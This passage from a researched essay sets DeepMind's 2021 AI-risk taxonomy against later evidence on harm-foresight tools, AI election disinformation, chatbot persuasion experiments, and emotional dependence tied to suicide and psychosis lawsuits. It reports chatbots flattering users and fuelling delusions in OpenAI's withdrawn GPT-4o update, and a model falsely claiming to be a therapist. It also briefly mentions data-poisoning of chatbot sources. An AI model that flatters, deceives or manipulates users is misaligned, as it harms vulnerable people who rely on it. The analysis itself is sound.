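This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reading a taxonomy will train people to foresee harm, but the test was narrow. Participants no longer had the guide in the last task, whereas a reviewer at work can keep the list open. The guide also combined two resources, so the result doesn't isolate the taxonomy's effect. The statistical tests compared each group's change with zero, not with the changes in the other groups.

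Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the harms that participants listed. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of 989 harms without knowing which aid had been used. The average ratings did not change after participants used any of the aids. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

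### Do they name different harms?

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) replaced the list with a grid. The rows are people or groups a system might affect, and the columns are ways it might go wrong. For each cell, the tool generates the beginning of a short story, and crowd workers or a language model complete it with a harm. In one story about a hiring system, the reader imagines being an applicant whom the software has wrongly classified as unqualified. Other rows include the hiring manager, the applicant's family and future applicants.

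The researchers tried this on five imaginary systems, for hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring workplace messages and diagnosing disease. They compared 4,113 harms suggested by 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, separately and combined. The workers and the model came up with similar numbers of unique harms but significantly different types, and the combined set was larger and more diverse than either alone. The types also varied with the kind of error. For example, hiring software may harm the company when it wrongly approves someone and the applicant when it wrongly rejects them. A grid like this makes people specify how a harm would come about and which way the system would err.

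Small changes in the stories' wording also affected the responses. When early versions didn't explain how anyone would use the system's predictions, both the workers and GPT-3 tended to describe misuses of the system rather than the consequences of its errors.

Nine responsible-AI professionals reviewed the results. They found harms they believed they would not have thought of themselves, but also pointed out that the tool could replace the work of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

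Stories also broadened people's answers in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025). This experiment compared a control group with one that received only stories and another that also discussed them interactively. The researchers sorted the harms that people named into 17 of Shelby and colleagues' subtypes and measured the spread with Shannon entropy:

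H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of harms in subtype i. H is zero if every harm falls into one subtype, and it rises as the harms spread out. H was 2.329 in the control group, 2.927 with stories alone and 3.701 with discussion. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of subtypes that would produce the same H if harms were divided evenly among them, which was about 5, 8 and 13 respectively. Harms to culture and to political life appeared only in the discussion group.

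A wider spread of harms isn't necessarily better foresight. In the control group, 79% of the harms concerned health, loss of services or benefits, and privacy, which may well be the most common harms from healthcare software. The measure also depends on the taxonomy, since a harm outside the 17 subtypes could not raise the count.

Other researchers have used stories to evaluate the transparency rule in the EU's AI Act. GPT-4 wrote pairs of scenarios about generative AI in the media, one with the rule and one without, and 234 people rated them for severity, plausibility, magnitude and effects on vulnerable groups. The participants thought the rule would reduce harms to labour and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security, though their ratings don't measure its actual effects.

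Some newer tools build a taxonomy into their suggestions. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prompts GPT-4.1 to propose a specific risk and tag it with one of DeepMind's six areas. The prompt includes "creates bias in the system" as an example of a risk that is too vague, and a statement that software misjudges résumés with non-English names as a preferable one. The second example is better because it states who is harmed and how. But the prompt has no tag for a risk outside the six areas, such as a failure of the AI system itself.

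### What news stories add

*RiskLens* (2026) describes another group of tools, which draw on documented cases. One of them, BLIP, collects and summarises online articles about the undesirable consequences of technology, and Farsight's news articles serve a similar purpose. Real cases can remind developers of harms that a general category would not.

They may also distort people's sense of frequency. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They thought accidents killed about as many as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Their estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, even after the researchers controlled for the true numbers. This doesn't prove the newspapers caused the errors, since public concern can also influence what newspapers print. Still, a developer who sees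 five articles about deepfakes and none about people slowly losing a skill could easily misjudge which is more common.

### 8,356 imagined risks at work

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to generate possible harms on a much larger scale. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 jobs from a US government database and prompted GPT-4o-mini for up to five ways an AI agent could cause trouble in each task. An agent here is a system that can act toward a goal with some independence. The model produced 8,356 scenarios.

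Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios about their own job. Their ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. A second language model rated the whole collection 4.81 for plausibility but 1.80 for originality. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the second model recognised patterns from its training text, and they ask whether new kinds of risk might be harder to find this way.

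They then sorted the scenarios, along with 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents, into the 12 categories of the taxonomy in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Where a scenario didn't fit, they looked for recurring themes and added categories or subcategories. The extended taxonomy has 15 categories. The largest are erroneous actions by agents, with 31% of the generated scenarios, and the erosion of workers' abilities, with 21%. The researchers warn that these shares do not estimate how often these problems occur at work.

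None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into the category of geopolitical and security risks. The category exists only because of the real incidents, even though the researchers had far fewer of those. The model probably produced none because it considered one job task at a time. La Malfa and colleagues give that explanation for why only 0.4% of the collection concerned society as a whole. Generating thousands more scenarios from the same instructions might not have helped much.

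The study also shows that a taxonomy can have a category for nearly every harm and still give little information about many of them. Twenty-six workers classified 130 risks using the new taxonomy, the older one and MIT's, and could answer that no category fitted. They found a category for about 127, 125 and 126 of the risks respectively. With MIT's taxonomy, however, 52% of the answers went to a single broad category for AI safety, failures and limitations.

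### Imagined harms and later events

The experiments with Farsight, AHA! and healthcare stories counted harms, rated them or measured their variety, none of which depends on whether a harm happened. La Malfa and colleagues added real incidents, but used them to build the taxonomy, not to score the scenarios as predictions. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared named risks with recorded incidents and found that both developers and researchers had given too little attention to misuse and misinformation.

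It is hard to test a tool that uses a language model on past events, because the model's training text may describe them. Buçinca and colleagues open their paper with the algorithm that British authorities used to predict exam grades in 2020, which gave 40% of students lower grades than expected. If AHA! were given a description of that system and produced the complaints that followed, its answer could come from memory rather than foresight. A fairer test would record the harms that people with and without a list foresee before a product's release, and compare both sets with what users report a year later.

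The evidence so far supports a limited conclusion. Naming a possibility makes people give it more weight, and specific people, errors and stories help them think of more varied harms. In the Farsight experiment, people who had used a written guide that included a taxonomy did not name more harms afterwards. People, including experts, tend to give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out, even when it has a line for "other".

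The professionals who reviewed AHA! disagreed about whether to use it at the start or only as a check on one's own ideas. The fault-tree results favour the second option. A reviewer who writes down possible harms before opening a taxonomy can use it to find what she missed. If a harm on her own list fits none of the categories, the taxonomy might have led her to overlook it if she had read it first.

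## Election disinformation: the forecast and the outcome

Weidinger and colleagues wrote DeepMind's 2021 list of risks before most of the events in question, so it can be compared with what happened, a test that the experiments on foresight lacked. They labelled disinformation an "anticipated" risk. Disinformation is false information created to mislead, whereas misinformation can be an honest mistake. Over the next three years, disinformation became one of the most widely discussed dangers of AI, and in 2023 and 2024 nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in a national election.

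### What the 2021 entry predicted

In the entry's invented exchange, a user asks for an article about the vice president running a child pornography ring, and the model writes it. Weidinger and colleagues mainly argued that language models could make disinformation cheaper, because a model could produce hundreds of texts for a person to choose from and a campaign would need fewer writers. They also mentioned the opposing view that hiring people would remain cheaper, and they did not know whether propagandists had any reason to prefer language models to simpler methods.

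The taxonomy's entry on disinformation describes false "majority opinions", where a few people make a view look popular, as arguably the biggest danger. This had already happened with cruder software. In 2017 automated submissions overwhelmed a US government consultation on rules for internet providers, and by one estimate bots posted about a fifth of all tweets about the 2016 presidential election. The entry also suggests that disinformation might shift from a few fixed items that go viral to personalised conversations. The neighbouring entry, on fraud and manipulation, adds that a campaign could simulate a voter to find the message most likely to work.

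Most of the evidence about language models themselves came from demonstrations. A college student used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and few readers noticed that a model had written it. This showed that generated text could attract readers, but not that it could change their political views.

Warnings before the 2024 elections were much less cautious. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (AI-generated pictures, videos or recordings that pass for real ones) to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding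 AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark* calls the alarm before the US election premature and based on very little evidence.

### What researchers counted in 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. They report whether each case was meant to deceive and, if so, what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

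Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were satire or chatbots' mistakes, and many were ordinary campaign material. One Californian candidate had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that an actor, a video editor or someone skilled with Photoshop could have made something similar without AI for at most a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

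The most famous case was a robocall in January 2024 that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to tell up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. A human impersonator would have charged more, but the saving was small compared with the $6 million fine that the political consultant behind the call faced.

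The News Literacy Project, which documented false stories about the US election, found "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content. Cheap fakes are older, cruder manipulations, such as a slowed-down video that makes a politician seem drunk. They can take little skill to make. In a clip from India, somebody cut the word "not" from an opposition leader's speech so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

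The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute followed the elections as they happened. Its May 2024 report found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that CETaS identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in June and July, during the British general election. Europarabct gives a count of 11 for the French and European Parliament elections combined. CETaS later found far more in the US campaign but still called the volume "relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

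Overall, the centre found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected election results in 2024. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell gave a British parliamentary committee two main reasons in January 2025. AI-generated falsehoods were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed them often agreed with them already.

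In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler (2024) likewise judged AI campaigns less common and less effective than most people had expected. But they described a China-based operation that spread deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president before the January 2024 election. Microsoft called it the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election.

### Why free production might change little

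Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that fears about AI misinformation depend on three assumptions: that AI will increase the production of misinformation more than that of reliable information, that people will see this misinformation, and that it will persuade them. They grant the first for the sake of argument and dispute the other two.

The formula in the first section multiplies the number of people exposed by the chance of harm and its severity. It doesn't include the cost of making a fake, so cheaper production increases the harm only if that cost was what kept fakes from reaching people. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group pays $300 for a false video and $30,000 to promote it. If AI makes the video free, the group saves about 1% of its budget and still has to spend $30,000 to get people to watch.

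Demand also limits the effect of new disinformation. People with strong political views already have plenty of false stories to choose from, and a new one competes for the same attention. A crude fake is often enough for those who share it, since they mostly agree with its message and don't examine it closely. People who disagree are hard to convince even with a perfect fake. Simon and Altay cite a review of research on online misinformation, which found that exposure to false content is low and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people who look for it.

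A video's influence also depends on how much viewers trust its source. A shaky phone video on the BBC will have more influence than a polished one from a stranger, because viewers expect the BBC to have checked it. AI can make a video look better, but it does little to improve the reputation of whoever posts it.

Professional, well-funded campaigns change few voters' minds, and AI-generated falsehoods would have to be considerably more effective to decide an election. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In a separate experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The ads had only small effects on who turned out to vote.

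The argument has limits, and its supporters acknowledge some of them. Kapoor and Narayanan think it applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters equally well. Simon and Altay accept that false content could have more effect where voters have little other information. That may be the case in many local elections. Stockwell points out that voters in these elections are often more open-minded and that fewer fact-checkers are watching.

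*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a partly different explanation for why AI disinformation was less of a problem in the 2024 elections than forecast. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote their own side, because hidden attacks risked legal penalties and damage to their reputations. If those risks were an important reason, creators could become less restrained as the risks fall, even if voters' attention remains limited.

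### What the counts could have missed

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that WIRED's list of known deepfakes may have many gaps, but reply that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which covers a longer period, has only 133 entries. That is some reassurance, but both lists depend on people noticing and reporting fakes. The most convincing fakes are therefore the least likely to be included, and both lists could easily miss them.

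The counts also focus on pictures, sound and video, while DeepMind's list covered only text. A comment written by a model looks much like any other comment. Intersec (2025) reports that CETaS found AI bot farms imitating American voters in the US campaign. These match the "false majority opinions" of 2021 much more closely than the Biden call does.

The supply and demand argument, which assumes that people choose what to read and ignore the rest, is weaker when someone is faking a majority. The number of messages can mislead even if nobody reads each one carefully. In a public consultation, officials may have to process every submission. Faking 10,000 citizens convincingly takes 10,000 different letters, which are much easier to produce with a language model.

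Some harms do not depend on changing votes. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them, and warns that it could discourage other women from standing for election. He also reports that some voters could not tell whether genuine election material was real. One candidate suffered online abuse after a false rumour, prompted by his profile picture, that he did not exist. Politicians can exploit this confusion by dismissing an embarrassing recording as a deepfake, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend.

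Simon and Altay doubt that trust will collapse, since surveys show that people still turn to established news organisations. They also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. This scepticism does make people harder to persuade, as they argue, but it is also an error that deepfakes might make worse. Counting viral fakes would not reveal a slow decline in trust. Detecting one would take surveys that follow people for years and some way to separate the effect of AI from the many other reasons for distrusting the news.

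### What a conversation can do

Most of the election fakes in 2024 were visual or audio. On 4 December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published experiments on chatbots that argue with people. Such chatbots are closer to the interactive disinformation that Weidinger and colleagues had mentioned.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

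The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points. Talking with a model was also more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | +1.6 | Larger models more accurate when later training was the same |
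| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Information about the user | +0.4 | – |

Personalisation, which many people had feared most, never increased persuasion by as much as one point. The number of factual claims mattered far more. Models instructed to use facts were 27% more persuasive than models instructed only to persuade, and were also more persuasive than those that told stories or appealed to the listener's moral values.

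But many of the extra facts were wrong. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. David Rand, an author of both studies, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that models that have to supply a great many facts run out of accurate ones. The experiment supports him, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of supplying so many facts. This makes disinformation harder to distinguish from misinformation, because a campaign could spread a lot of false information with a chatbot that it had told only to be convincing.

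The *Nature* study tested how chatbots affected support for candidates in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot for about six minutes in the late summer of 2024. Supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points on a 100-point scale towards Kamala Harris after talking to a chatbot that favoured her, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Among 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* adds that about one in 10 participants in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in how they intended to vote.

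Chatbots have since beaten expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Cheap, fast writing does help with persuasion, but the benefit came from more claims within one conversation rather than from the larger number of articles forecast in the 2021 entry.

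Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the speaker had lied or made things up.

### From the laboratory to an election

These effects are much larger than those of political advertising, but several things would limit their influence on an election. One is that they fade. In the *Science* study, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the debating study, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to 10 months, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Conversations with a chatbot in the spring would therefore have little effect on a November election unless they were repeated.

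*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour directly and found that AI can influence it as well as opinions, but the conversations that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act.

Reach may be the largest obstacle. The participants were paid to take part, and few people would spend nine minutes arguing about taxation with an unknown account. Suppose a covert chatbot managed to talk to 300,000 of a country's 30 million voters, and one in 25 changed their voting intention, as in the American experiment. That would be 12,000 people, or 0.04% of the electorate, before any fading. It could decide an extremely close race and no other. (The size of the electorate and the number of conversations are invented.)

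Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and the companies that build them can decide which positions the chatbots will argue for. These companies already have an audience, so Simon and Altay's point about scarce attention applies much less to them than to outsiders trying to reach one. The 2021 entry, listed under "malicious uses", does not cover political influence by a chatbot's owner.

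In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* still reported little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion using such systems. By 2026, according to the debating study, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI for two-way text conversations with the public. By then OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its safety framework.

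### Elections since 2024

AI misuse in elections continued after 2024. CETaS describes 2025 cases that included financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties worsened the problem, as did data-poisoning attacks, which plant false material for chatbots to pick up.

*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that millions of people were using chatbots to find and create election information in the months before the November vote. This use of chatbots weakens the argument about reach. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already looking for information, so a propagandist who has poisoned the chatbot's sources does not have to pay to promote anything.

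In 2025, Simon and Altay expected such changes to matter less than people feared. In the surveys they cite, 5% of people got news from generative AI in 2024 and 7% did in 2025. They compare a chatbot's wrong answers to the mistakes friends and relatives make all the time, which seldom change anyone's politics. They also expected habit and lack of skill to slow campaigns' use of AI. Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, had found that most campaign teams in 2024 used AI for minor jobs such as drafting emails. A later survey of American political consultants found growing use, but still mainly for administration.

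To measure the effect on votes, researchers would need to compare voters who saw AI-generated material, or asked a chatbot about the election, with similar voters who did neither. Ideally, they would assign voters to the two groups at random.

### How the forecast did

The 2021 entry correctly predicted the kind of harm. People have used generative AI to deceive voters in several countries, including the United States and Taiwan. However, many of the best-known cases involved audio or images, which the taxonomy excluded. Weidinger and colleagues were also partly predicting the growth of an existing harm, since they wrote that simpler bots had already created false impressions of majority opinion.

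The entry was partly right about the mechanism. Production did become cheaper, but the saving was at most a few hundred dollars for each deceptive item of 2024. The entry's one-sentence suggestion about interactive disinformation has proved more accurate than its main argument about cost. Personalisation has mattered little so far, while the number of factual claims, which the entry does not mention, has mattered a great deal.

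The entry gives no magnitude, only a statement that the likelihood needed more analysis, so nothing that happened in 2024 could contradict it. The World Economic Forum and Jourová did imply a magnitude, and the evidence from that year gives little support to their claims about AI. The Forum's ranking is harder to judge as a whole, because it covered false information of every kind, including politicians' ordinary lies. (A later section describes how 272 experts rated the risk of false information.)

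The entry also gives no date for the harm. Public warnings focused on 2024, which was too early if the danger comes mainly from conversation with language models. An election office that relaxed its precautions after that year's reassuring counts would have relaxed them about a year before the persuasion experiments appeared in *Science* and *Nature*.

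## Emotional dependence on chatbots: a category without the specific outcome

The persuasion experiments measured how chatbots changed people's opinions in about nine minutes. But many people talk to chatbots every day for months, and some become attached to them. Since October 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over suicides and delusions that they believe such conversations caused. DeepMind's 2021 list includes several related dangers but not emotional dependence on chatbots.

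### What the list said about human-like systems

The entry on overreliance includes an invented exchange in which a user feels anxious and sad and wants therapy or a friend. The model claims to be a qualified therapist and asks when the anxiety comes on. Weidinger and colleagues expected people to assume that a system that talks like a person also has empathy and sound judgement, and so to trust it too much. This could happen even if users didn't mistake the system for a person. In a 2012 study that the paper cites, people responded more socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

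According to the entry, a user might rely on such a system where mistakes are dangerous, as in psychotherapy, or might find that it can't do what they hoped. The only psychological harm the entry lists is "disappointment", which could loosely include the grief some users feel when a company discontinues a chatbot companion (discussed in a later section), but not a suicide.

The next entry, on exploited trust, is mostly about privacy. People may tell a chatbot things they would hide from another person for fear of being judged, and a company could use what it learns for surveillance or to build "addictive applications". Near the end, Weidinger and colleagues compare chatbots to video recommendation systems. If developers optimise a chatbot for the same measures of success, users may spend too much time with it and feel worse. This is the list's closest match to emotional dependence, and it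 is one paragraph under a heading about nudging and manipulation.

### Suicide as a single answer

Suicide appears in two other entries on the list, and in both the danger is a single bad reply. The first is under information hazards, which covers harm from true information. A user asks how to end their life, and the model answers truthfully without recommending a helpline. Weidinger and colleagues call such an answer "correct but poor" and accept that it could contribute to self-harm. The same entry covers leaked military secrets. The second entry, on false information, includes the trial in which a chatbot told a fictitious patient to kill themselves.

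That framing suggests testing a model by sending it the question and checking whether the reply mentions a helpline. A model could pass every time and still do what the families describe. They say that over weeks, a chatbot became a confidant, agreed with whatever the user felt, and replaced people who might have noticed that something was wrong. An evaluator who scores replies one at a time could miss this, because each reply might look kind.

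Long use also makes ordinary failures more likely. If a safeguard fails in a share *f* of replies, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 replies fails (an invented rate) and failures are independent, the chance of receiving at least one failure rises from 0.1% for a person who gets a single reply to 95% for a person who gets 3,000 replies over several months. Assuming independence probably understates the risk, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* identifies long conversations as a setting where the company's safeguards need strengthening.

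### Megan Garcia and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI, an app for role-playing with invented characters, heavily. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent, according to The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). The judge let most of her claims proceed.

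In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The parties did not disclose the terms, and because they settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

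Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the conversations moved from schoolwork to his distress and that the chatbot drew him away from his family. *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* (PPC Land) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The parents say that nothing then ended the conversations or brought in another person. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that they amended the complaint in October to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before he died.

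OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. If the first claim is right, ChatGPT repeatedly did what the 2021 entry on suicide recommends. The referrals may have helped for a time, but they did not prevent his death.

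OpenAI also attributed the harm to misuse and "unforeseeable use", according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, and cited its user agreement, which forbids using ChatGPT to discuss suicide. That rule is some evidence that somebody foresaw such use. However, defendants often plead several alternatives at once, and someone can foresee a question about suicide without foreseeing months of attachment, as the 2021 list shows.

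In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the shared issue as whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product.

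Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints over two days in October, including eight from state attorneys general. The states argue that OpenAI had its models flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. This allegation closely resembles the 2021 comparison with video recommendations, though the states still have to prove it.

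### Delusions, and people who never used the chatbot

Some plaintiffs describe a loss of contact with reality. Two who sued in October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared his delusions with the chatbot and that it drove him deeper into them.

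In these accounts, the chatbot causes harm by agreeing with the user. Weidinger and colleagues knew of this mechanism but applied it only to stereotypes, citing earlier work that distinguishes a chatbot that introduces a stereotype from a "yea-sayer" that goes along with the user's. If they had extended the idea to users' beliefs about themselves, or about people they think are persecuting them, they would have anticipated these lawsuits much better than they did with the word "disappointment".

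Chatbot use may also harm people who never used the chatbot. A federal court is hearing a claim that a man's conversations with ChatGPT led him to kill his mother and himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. The 2021 entries on human-like systems deal almost entirely with harm to users, so they also largely miss harm to others.

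### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the release, so this update played no part in his case. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI admitted that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

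OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable replies highly, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. The company's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company's release process did not test for sycophancy, the usual term for such excessive agreement, and did not yet incorporate its research on emotional reliance.

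By then, NIST's profile had named emotional entanglement (July 2024), and OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4o had included a section on emotional reliance (August 2024). OpenAI's staff therefore already had a name for the risk, but they lacked a measurement that could have stopped the release.

When OpenAI withdrew the update, it only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which also had a reputation for agreeing too much. OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died the day before the removal. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from a prescribed medicine and urged her to hide this from her doctors. The first allegation fits the 2021 entry on bad medical information. The second is closer to what the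 other families describe, because the chatbot allegedly cut her off from people who could have helped.

### From a small percentage to a number of people

Lawsuits show that some people may have suffered serious harm, but not how many. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how often its users show signs of crisis or attachment. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, sets these estimates beside OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users. The estimated rate for signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07%, which would be 560,000 users.

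| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups can overlap, so adding them up may count some people more than once. The number of people in at least one group is between 1.2 million, if one group contains the other two, and 2.96 million, if nobody is in more than one. The yearly total is even less certain. Based on the weekly figure alone, the number of people who showed signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

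When signs are this rare, false alarms may make up much of the count while some real cases go unnoticed, as with the newspaper's image detector in the section on risk reviews. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. People who are already ill or desperate may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at night. There will be many such people among 800 million users, whatever effect the chatbot has on them.

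In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. Matthew Raine (2025), Adam's father, cited the figure in testimony to the US Senate. Altman had reasoned that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide and that about a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT. His estimate assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT causes suicides, prevents them or has no effect.

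### What trials can detect

Researchers can find out whether chatbots cause distress only by randomly assigning who uses one, or how. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published such a trial in March 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less with other people.

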